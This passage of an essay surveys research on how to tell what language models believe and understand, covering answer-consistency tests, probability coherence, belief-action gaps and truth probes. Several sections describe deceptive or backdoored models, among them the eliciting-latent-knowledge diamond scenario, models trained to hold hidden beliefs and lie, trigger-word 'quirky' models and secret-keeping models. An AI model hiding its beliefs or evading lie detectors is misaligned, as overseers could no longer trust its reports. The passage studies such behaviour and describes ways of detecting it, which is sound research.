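Earlier researchers did try to predict a model's answers about one thing from its answers about another. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022), by Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, opens with a question very close to the one about Vienna: if a model answers "yes" to "Are mountains tall?", does it know what a mountain is? They credit work such as Peter Hase and colleagues' 2021 paper on detecting and updating models' beliefs with helping to establish how far models have beliefs, but they wanted a measure that would let people predict what a model would get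 right.

The researchers took multiple-choice questions about everyday matters and searched ConceptNet, a database of facts linking concepts, for facts that connected the concepts in each question. They turned these facts into yes/no questions, such as whether books are used for school, and added an equal number whose answer was "no", because some models said "yes" to nearly everything. They then used a model's score on these yes/no questions to predict whether it would answer the original question correctly.

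The background answers were only somewhat predictive. Prediction generally improved with size across ten models with up to 66 billion parameters, but this is hard to interpret because Sahu and colleagues used average precision, which is higher when the questions a model answers correctly are ranked near the top. A random ranking scores about as high as the share of questions the model gets right, so a more accurate model would tend to score higher even if its background answers had no predictive value. The study predicted only whether an answer would be correct, not which wrong answer a model would give.

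*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models that accepted a statement also accepted what it entails. It found that larger models were somewhat more coherent, though Claude-1.2, an early Claude model, was more coherent than its larger successors.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, give better evidence that answers to neighbouring questions matter. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote about eight questions around each answer. In one example, the fact is that Marcelo Viana was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the neighbouring questions might concern the rest of Viana's career. If p is the share of attempts in which a model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for the neighbouring questions, the score is

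p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m).

A model scores 0.75 if it always gets the main question right and gets four neighbouring questions right 100%, 100%, 80% and 40% of the time. If it always gets one of the neighbouring questions wrong, it scores zero, however well it does on the others.

Xu and colleagues then took only the facts that a model had got right in all 30 attempts and tested the model under pressure, for example by having other speakers agree on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the 35% of facts with the best scores and by 23 to 29 points for the third with the worst. Answers to the main question alone couldn't have revealed this difference, since they had all been correct.

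This fits Wikforss's view that one should judge understanding by a set of beliefs, not a single sentence. But the experiment measured whether a model keeps its answer, which has more to do with belief than understanding.

*AGM-Bench*, a test of how models revise their beliefs, found that revising one belief can wrongly change unrelated ones. An observer who corrects a model about Vienna therefore can't assume that its other answers will stay the same.

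### The same question in a different setting

A model's answers are hard to predict across contents if its answer to a single question isn't stable. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested this stability by putting an irrelevant sentence before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They asked each question 30 times with such sentences and 30 times without, and measured how much the answers changed.

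Stable answers were more likely to be correct. On the arithmetic questions, a correct answer was more stable than an incorrect one 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models (chance is 50%). The figure was 82% for short factual questions and only 60% for high-school statistics. On all six sets of tasks, stability predicted correctness better than simply repeating the same question did. The models' own statements of confidence did little better than chance.

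That last result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities are very informative. They used a model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, which can be perfectly predictable even if the model is confidently wrong about Vienna, whereas Wu and colleagues used stated confidence to predict whether the model was right.

Newer models are generally more stable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question several times, while models trained further on narrow tasks often did, for example on questions about introspection and AI safety. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had high incoherence scores in the Potemkin study, but those models are older and had to judge examples they had written themselves. Many laboratory experiments use narrowly trained models, so the answers they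 study may be less coherent than those of the models people use.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

Probability theory lets an observer predict some answers exactly. If a model gives a statement a probability of 70%, it should give the denial 30%. If it gives the denial 60%, betting at its probabilities can guarantee a loss. A bettor would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false, spending $1.30 and always getting back $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

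Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the rules of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people. Since people who break these rules usually understand what they are judging, such mistakes are weak evidence that a model doesn't.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) looked at where the mistakes come from. They gave two models 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, a sentence could follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two did. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and Jev, which is designed to return probabilities instead of text.

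| Model and measure | Average distance of the two probabilities from a total of 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it states | 0.122 | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the first word | 0.293 | about 200 of 480 |

By the first-word measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs. It was just as unlikely to accept the denial when it was reworded without "not", to say that one of the other two labels applied, so the contradictions don't show that it misunderstood the word. Using Qwen's stated probability instead removed more than half of the error, which suggests that much of it came from how the researchers recorded the model's assent.

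Other models do much better on this test. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to almost exactly 1.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as different ratings for a film, either in one chat or in separate chats. The probabilities often conflicted across separate chats, but the stronger models were mostly coherent within one chat. An observer can therefore use coherence to predict an unseen answer more reliably if she asks the questions in one chat, although the model may then be making its later answers agree with its earlier ones.

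### Updating on new evidence

The rules of probability also determine how new evidence should change an answer. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave models part of a patient's record and then the rest. The models' revised probabilities of diabetes differed from what their earlier estimates implied by up to 30 percentage points on average. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the original one. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they didn't reason, but that modern reasoning models could calculate the exact answer to problems with a known solution.

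In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far several ways for models to take in evidence departed from Bayes' rule. Some were almost exactly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often gave better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong, so reasoning perfectly from it leads to worse answers. To predict such a model, an observer would have to learn its rule of thumb rather than assume it follows probability theory.

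Correctly inferring a model's degree of belief isn't enough to predict how it will respond to new evidence. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 7 times out of 10 and someone who has seen 70 heads out of 100 may both expect heads 70% of the time. If the next 16 tosses are all tails, the first person's proportion of heads falls to 27% and the second's only to 60%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this idea in nine open models by giving them identical new observations after they have reached the same prediction in different ways. How far the models' predictions moved depended less on the amount of earlier evidence than on its form, such as whether they had seen individual outcomes or read a summary. The largest models did no better than the smallest. Smolin and Wilder's single number, which describes a model's answers at one moment, may therefore not predict its answers after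 it learns something new.

### When models don't act on what they say

Pal and colleagues also asked seven models about future events and then had them bet on those events at the current market price. A model should bet on an event if it gives that event a higher probability than the market price implies. Each model bet on the side its stated belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. But most bets stayed on the same side when the researchers changed the models' goal, so the bets were consistent even though they often didn't match the stated beliefs.

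The models saw the market price only when they came to bet, and a sensible forecaster would take it into account. Doing so could explain smaller bets, but not bets on the opposite side. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and then sees a market price implying 40% may lower their estimate to 50%, which still favours betting on the event.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use a subtler test that doesn't assume what a model wants. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 20% probability of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only one group. If that group turns out to be sicker, the model had information that its stated 20% left out. In symbols, a stated probability p that reports everything the model knows should make the action a independent of the true state θ:

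a ⊥ θ | p.

The researchers ran this test on four diagnostic tasks. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout all failed it on every task, though mostly by small margins. Using a model's decision along with its stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Rounding might account for some of this, since a model could state "20%" for two patients whose probabilities it estimates at 18% and 22%, yet make different decisions about them.

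Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and clearly didn't in one. A model that passes both tests behaves as if it sincerely holds its stated belief, but the researchers point out that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass them too.

The three studies of decisions seem to disagree, partly because they measured different things.

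| Study | Models | Measure of belief | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Seven, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stated or token probability | Bets matched beliefs in direction at most 79% of the time |
| Yamin and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 | Stated probability | Decisions revealed a little extra information |
| Smolin and Wilder | Nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra | One number inferred from several answers | Ranking accuracy of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable |

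Pal and colleagues tested the oldest models and used the strictest measure. The same model could do badly in their study and well in Smolin and Wilder's. For example, a model might always act as if events were 20 percentage points less likely than the probabilities it gives. If it gives a probability of 60% and the market price is 50%, it bets against the event when it should bet on it. But its answers and decisions still rank events in the same order, so Smolin and Wilder could predict its decisions almost perfectly after fitting their formulas to a few hundred examples.

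Better models probably account for part of the difference too. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions switched close to the thresholds that the instructions implied, including those for bets, so it would probably bet more consistently than GPT-4o did. Reasoning also seems to help. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which reads beliefs from models' activations, found that the gap between belief and action shrank in all three sets of tasks after the models reasoned, from 0.47 to 0.27 in one of them.

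### What a good forecast is evidence of

An accurate prediction shows that a model's answers form a coherent pattern, but that may not be enough for understanding. A simple calculator could add up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, and convert the total into a probability of kidney disease. A few lines of code could make it recommend screening whenever that probability exceeds a chosen threshold, or accept any favourable bet. It would pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly, because one number would determine all its outputs, but hardly anyone would say it understood "This patient has kidney disease".

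Pragmatists equate understanding a sentence with being disposed to use it properly, so they can explain why the calculator fails. It can't say what kidneys do, draw any other conclusion from the diagnosis or recognize a joke about it. On their view, accurate predictions across many subjects and uses would be the best evidence of understanding, and high accuracy on 16 questions about one fact would be much weaker evidence. So far, studies that link answers about different facts have found weaker links than studies that ask about one fact in different ways.

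A referentialist would also ask whether the model knows what would make the sentence true. A model can be wrong about this and still have coherent probabilities. For instance, if it took "kidney disease" to mean liver disease, its bets could still match its stated probabilities. An internalist would ask whether the model's various answers use the same internal representation of the disease, which the answers alone can't show.

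## Probing a model's internal representations

An observer with access to a model's activations can look for such a representation with a probe. Most researchers have probed for truth. If a model internally distinguishes the sentences it takes to be true, a probe might reveal what it believes even when its answers are false or evasive.

### How a probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Vienna is in Austria" and "Vienna is in France". They run the model on one sentence at a time and record its activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, because by then attention has brought together information from the whole sentence. For Llama 3 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per sentence. They fit a classifier to these numbers and the labels, then test it on sentences they held back.

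The classifier is usually linear, and it turns the activations into a probability:

P(true | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·x + b))).

Here x is the list of activations and θ is a list of weights of the same length. To get θ·x, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. Researchers often choose θ and b by logistic regression, which looks for the values that fit the labels best. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend something simpler. They average the activations for the true sentences and for the false ones, and subtract:

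θ = μ_true − μ_false.

The result points from the false sentences towards the true ones, so researchers call it a truth direction.

Suppose a model computes only two numbers per sentence, and they average (1, 2) for the true training sentences and (−1, −2) for the false ones. Then θ = (2, 4), and b can be 0 because the two averages are equally far from zero in opposite directions. If the model computes (0.5, 0.5) for "Berlin is in Germany", the sentence's score θ·x is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the probe assigns it a 95% probability of being true.

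### Two reporters that agree on everything people can check

In this example, researchers fit a probe to sentences labelled true or false, then apply it to a new sentence about Berlin. An observer who has only the model's answers makes the same kind of inference. The labelled sentences correspond to the observer's evidence sentences, and the new sentence to the target. The inference works only if whatever separates the true labelled sentences from the false ones also indicates whether the new sentence is true.

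*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, such as being true and widely believed, true and easy to check online, or true and free of negation. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. Among the remaining sentences, truth and these other properties nearly always occur together, so a probe for any of them would do very well in tests.

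In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem that matters for the safety of powerful AI systems. They imagine a system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train an extra component, called the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training cases must be simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on them. The *direct translator* reports what the prediction system has worked out, while the *human simulator* reports what a person who watched the video would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that nobody could tell, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel any of the training cases,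 training favours the human simulator, because that reporter reproduces their mistakes.

A truth probe could go wrong in the same way. "Vienna is in Austria" is both true and what people would say, so training on such sentences can't separate the two. A probe that detected what people would say would be least useful for questions people can't answer themselves.

### Searching without labels

Human labels are one source of the problem, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method relies instead on the logical rule that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. Few other properties of sentences should behave like truth in this respect.

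For each yes/no question, they write one version that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make

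(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible, on average, over all the questions. The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The "min" term is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving everything 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, produce 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but a pair of 0.5s produces 0.25.

The trained probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no score could fall below 50%. Averaged over five models, the probe's accuracy was 71.2%. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for any lean towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In a more informative test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of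 one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore contained the right answer in many cases where the model gave the wrong one.

Removing the labels doesn't rule out the human simulator, though. Someone who would call a sentence true would usually call its negation false, so what people would say passes the same logical test. Levinstein and Herrmann make the point for any property P. Whatever P is,

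Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1.

A probe for "true and widely believed" can therefore give probabilities that add up just as well as those of a truth probe.

In practice the method also picked up whether a sentence contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences and their negations, and its accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they report, the probe gave an average of 97% or 99% to sentences without "not" and 4% or 1% to sentences with it. Those numbers satisfy the training formula almost perfectly even though they don't track truth. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but didn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even where the subtraction works, the next most prominent difference between the paired sentences may not be the one researchers want.

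### What happened when researchers added "not"

Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a probe on several topics and tested it on another. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers.

| Accuracy (%) | Scientific facts | Companies |
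|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences on a new topic | 81–83 | 72–77 |
| Negated sentences, with almost no negations in training | 37–41 | 43–56 |
| Negated sentences, after training on their ordinary versions and on negations from the other topic | 53–60 | 57–63 |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so the probe had learned a feature that tends to give the wrong answer on negated sentences. One candidate is whether the words belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not" in the sentence.

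If researchers had tested the probe only on ordinary sentences, they would have seen it work well across topics and concluded that it detected truth. New topics were a weak test because they all shared the feature that made the probe work. An observer who questions a model about one European capital after another has the same problem.

Marks and Tegmark followed up with carefully built sets of simple sentences and three Llama 2 models. They found that training a probe on sentences together with their opposites helped it judge new sentences, even ones with a completely different form. They trained one probe only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching sentences with "smaller". On the larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, it was over 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word meant what a sentence claimed.

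They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text, since true sentences were usually the probable ones in some of their sets. Among negated sentences, the true ones were usually improbable. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of negated sentences like this one.

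Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the early probes had failed. They describe the activations for a sentence on a given topic as approximately

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The *general* truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for ordinary sentences and from true to false for negated ones. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences can't tell the two directions apart and ends up with a mixture.

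The two-number model shows what goes wrong. Let μ be zero, t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2). The averages for ordinary sentences are then the same as before, and a probe trained on those sentences has θ = (2, 4). Training on both kinds of sentence gives θ = (2, 0) instead. The probe classifies a sentence as true if its score is positive.

| Sentence | Activations | Score after training on ordinary sentences | Score after training on both kinds |
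|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna is in Austria (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Vienna is in France (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Vienna is not in France (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Vienna is not in Austria (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

A probe that used this structure was 94% accurate on topics it hadn't seen, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of sentences. On sentences joined with "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, accuracy fell to 75% for the probe and 70% for logistic regression. Both are well above chance, but the drop is large for such a small change in form. Bürger and colleagues also found that they could still separate true sentences about cities from false ones after removing both directions from the activations. Models evidently have other features that correlate with truth on only one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic may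 learn to rely on those.

### Newer tests on truth and lies

Later evidence on ordinary factual sentences is fairly encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the next words better. A very small model built to study this first memorized facts and only much later developed a direction that separated true from false. The explanation is plausible, but it fits the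 human simulator nearly as well, because when writers share a misconception, a model predicts their next sentence better by tracking what they believe than by tracking the truth.

To test whether a probe detects what a model knows or only what it will say, researchers need models whose answers differ from what they have reason to think the model knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the correct answer. This is good evidence that a probe can do more than repeat the model's output. But training a model to give wrong answers when it sees one name may change very little inside it, which would make the correct answer easy to recover.

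Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set a harder test. He trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and used their written reasoning to verify that they held them. He compared these with 31 open models, of up to a trillion parameters, that lied only because of their prompts. Probes and other detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. A detector based on the model's written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 82%, though Cooney notes that this is partly because he selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

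To score the probe, such studies also need another way to establish what the model believes. Cooney used written reasoning. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. The probe's labels therefore come from the model's other answers, which must be reliable.

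### Who did what to whom

Even a perfect truth probe would not show whether a model understands a sentence. It would show that the model takes "Austria is the capital of Vienna" to be false, but the model might do that merely because the sentence is unlike anything in its training text. An internalist wants to know whether the model, when it processes the sentence, represents Austria as the capital and Vienna as the country.

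In 2024, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt built what they call *propositional probes* for this kind of structure. When a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probe should return the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and that Laura works as a physicist. It has to detect the names and jobs and also match each person to the right job, since "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse" contains the same words.

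Ordinary probes first identify the names and jobs from the activations at each word. The method then compares the part of those activations where words that belong together have similar values, which Feng and colleagues call the binding subspace. Suppose this part were just two numbers, (1, 0) for "Greg" and "nurse" and (0, 1) for "Laura" and "physicist". Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products gives 1 for Greg and nurse but 0 for Greg and physicist, so the probe matches Greg with nurse.

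Feng and colleagues fitted the probes to simple template sentences, but the probes still worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The researchers also tested cases in which hidden instructions in the prompt, a planted trigger or gender bias caused a model to give answers that didn't match the text it was given. In these cases, the propositions the probes recovered matched the text more closely than the answers did.

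This is better evidence of understanding than a truth probe gives, because it concerns what a sentence says, whether or not the sentence is true. It also bears on premise 3, because if the model uses one procedure to link any name to any job, it can represent combinations it has never encountered. But the experiment covered only a short list of names and properties, and the researchers had to decide in advance which propositions the probe could return. Applying the result to the Vienna example would require a similar probe for "is the capital of", tested on pairs in both orders.

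### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can recover information that a model never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains this with an experiment on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or describing the board. It learned to produce legal moves. They then trained probes to identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

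The probe could succeed even if the model doesn't keep track of the board. The model's activations might contain only a record of the moves so far, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to work out the board from those moves. It's also possible that the model does represent the board but the probe relies on other information that the model doesn't use.

Researchers can settle whether a model uses an internal representation by changing its activations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified example, one number is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. Researchers can change the 1 to −1 partway through the calculation and see which moves the model then proposes. If the model uses that number to keep track of the board, it should propose moves that are legal with a white disc there. A model with only a list of moves and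 some unrelated numbers would propose the same moves as before. When Li and colleagues made changes of this kind, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board.

Marks and Tegmark ran the same kind of test on truth. They gave Llama 2 sentences such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", each followed by the words "This statement is:", and measured how much more probability the model gave to TRUE than to FALSE. They then added the probe's truth direction to the activations of false sentences, or subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means that this had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false sentences TRUE as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse. The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

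| Training sentences | How they chose θ | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Both probes trained on cities classified the Spanish sentences about equally well, but changing the activations along one probe's direction affected the model's answers far more than changing them along the other's. Classification accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The probe in the last row was poor at identifying truth in general, yet changing the activations along its direction still changed the answers a good deal, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why. An effect on the answers therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, just as editing a model so that it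 placed the Eiffel Tower elsewhere didn't prove that the model had stored the tower's location in one place.

### Four standards for an internal belief

These difficulties led Herrmann and Levinstein, the two philosophers who had tested the early probes, to propose four standards for belief-like representations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they suggest that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets these standards.

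*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. They justify this partly with the principle of charity and partly on the grounds that a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. Accuracy isn't sufficient, however. Their earlier paper gives the example of a man who predicts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and assuming the opposite. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them. A probe could likewise extract correct answers that the model doesn't accept.

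*Coherence* requires the representation to assign the same truth value to sentences that mean the same, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the sentence that joins them. Burns and colleagues' method shows that coherence isn't enough either, because other properties can be equally coherent.

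*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail, even though someone who knew about the switch could still use it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is mainly practical. A model might represent truth in many separate ways and still have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could use what they had learned about one subject to read its beliefs about a new one.

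*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. In one of their examples, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the representation as a belief. This test is more demanding than having the model print TRUE or FALSE, and harder to carry out, because a belief's effect depends on the model's goal. Smolin and Wilder's inferred degree of belief predicts many such decisions, but it summarizes the model's answers and may not correspond to any one internal state.

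By these standards, the truth directions in Llama models do well on accuracy and reasonably well on uniformity across simple topics. They are weaker on coherence, because accuracy drops to 75% for statements with "and" and "or". There is good evidence that the models use these directions when they print a verdict, but little evidence that they use them in advice or other behaviour. Since all four standards come in degrees, these results make the representations somewhat belief-like, and a newer model might do better.

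Three of these standards for belief apply to understanding with little change. The model's representation of what "Austria is the capital of Vienna" says should match its representation of what "Vienna has Austria as its capital" says. It should also have the same form as the representations of similar sentences about other countries, and the model should use it when drawing conclusions. Accuracy needs more adjustment, because the representation has to match what the sentence says, even when the sentence is false. If the model represented this sentence as saying that Vienna is the capital of Austria, it would have an accurate belief but would have misread the sentence.

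### Encoding more than it says

When a probe does better than the model's own answers, the model may have information that it doesn't express. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this for factual questions in 2025. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and defined knowledge as the share of pairs that a scoring method puts in the right order:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

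For example, two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, and a method that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83. *External* knowledge uses scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives an answer, while *internal* knowledge uses a probe's scores. Across three open models, internal knowledge was higher by an average of 40%, the same relative difference as between 0.5 and 0.7. In some cases, the probe ranked a correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

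A gap like this makes a model's failure to answer weak evidence of ignorance. The gap fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they can't recall. But the measurement doesn't establish that the model has hidden *knowledge*. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers, so the probe may have learned to combine clues that the model never combines. We could attribute the knowledge to the model only if a test showed that the model uses the information the probe finds, as with the Othello probe.

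In a bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) looked for a similar gap in entailment. The thesis used about 9,800 sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, such as "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head" and "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress". For each pair, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One model, Olmo 3 7B, was trained almost entirely on English text. When the model was asked directly for the relation, its performance collapsed in Japanese, but linear probes could still recover the relation from its middle and later layers in all four languages.

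The comparison suggests that an observer who questioned Olmo in Japanese would underestimate it, though it is hard to say by how much. He compared each probe with one trained on a control task, to check that the probe wasn't just powerful enough to learn anything, but this doesn't remove clues in the sentences themselves. In the English pairs, the two sentences shared on average 61% of their words when one entailed the other, 66% when they contradicted each other, and only 36% when they were unrelated. The other languages show the same pattern. A probe could identify many unrelated pairs just from a trace of this overlap. Olmo's poor answers may also reflect difficulty following instructions in Japanese more than difficulty with entailment.

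Even so, when a model can't state what follows from a sentence, a probe can help show whether the problem is recall or expression rather than understanding.

### Putting activations into words

Each of these probes answers a single question that researchers chose in advance. Newer tools are meant to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In late 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues presented *activation oracles*, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. An observer could record the activations for "Austria is the capital of Vienna" and ask the oracle which one is the country.

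To check such answers, researchers need activations whose content they already know. They can, for example, train a model to keep a secret, like the model that hides what it knows about the user's sex, and see whether the oracle can discover it. In tests on secret-keeping models and others with planted traits, activation oracles matched or beat earlier methods that read activations, even though the oracles had not been trained on activations from those models.

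Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, put a model's activations into words without requiring anyone to know what the activations represent. One language model writes a description of some activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that allows a close reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activations.

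The description could still be wrong in places. One that correctly mentioned Vienna, Austria and capitals might produce nearly the right numbers even if it swapped the two places, and their order is the detail that matters for the question about understanding. The language model that writes the description can also fill gaps with plausible guesses. If it writes that the model being studied takes Austria to be a country, it may have supplied that fact itself, just as a probe might supply the rules of Othello.

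As a control, researchers can give the describing model the original sentence without the activations. If its description is just as good, the activations added nothing. Researchers can also swap the two names in the sentence and check that the description changes accordingly. Another test is to alter the activations to match a different description and check that the model's answers change to fit it. For "Austria is the capital of Vienna", the altered model should name a different place than before when asked which of the two is the city according to the sentence.

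## What behaviour and internal evidence can each establish

In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared questioning a speaker with inspecting the speaker's internal workings. He was replying to Quine, who doubted that there are facts about what a word means beyond facts about which things speakers apply it to.

### Carnap's robot

Carnap imagines a linguist studying the German of a man called Karl. One dictionary translates Karl's word "Pferd" as "horse", and another as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, Karl's answers about real animals fit both. But the linguist can describe a horse with a horn on its forehead, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a Pferd. If he says no, that supports the first dictionary. Asking a model which place would be a city if Zorvia were the capital of Plint similarly uses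 an imagined case to test what the model understands.

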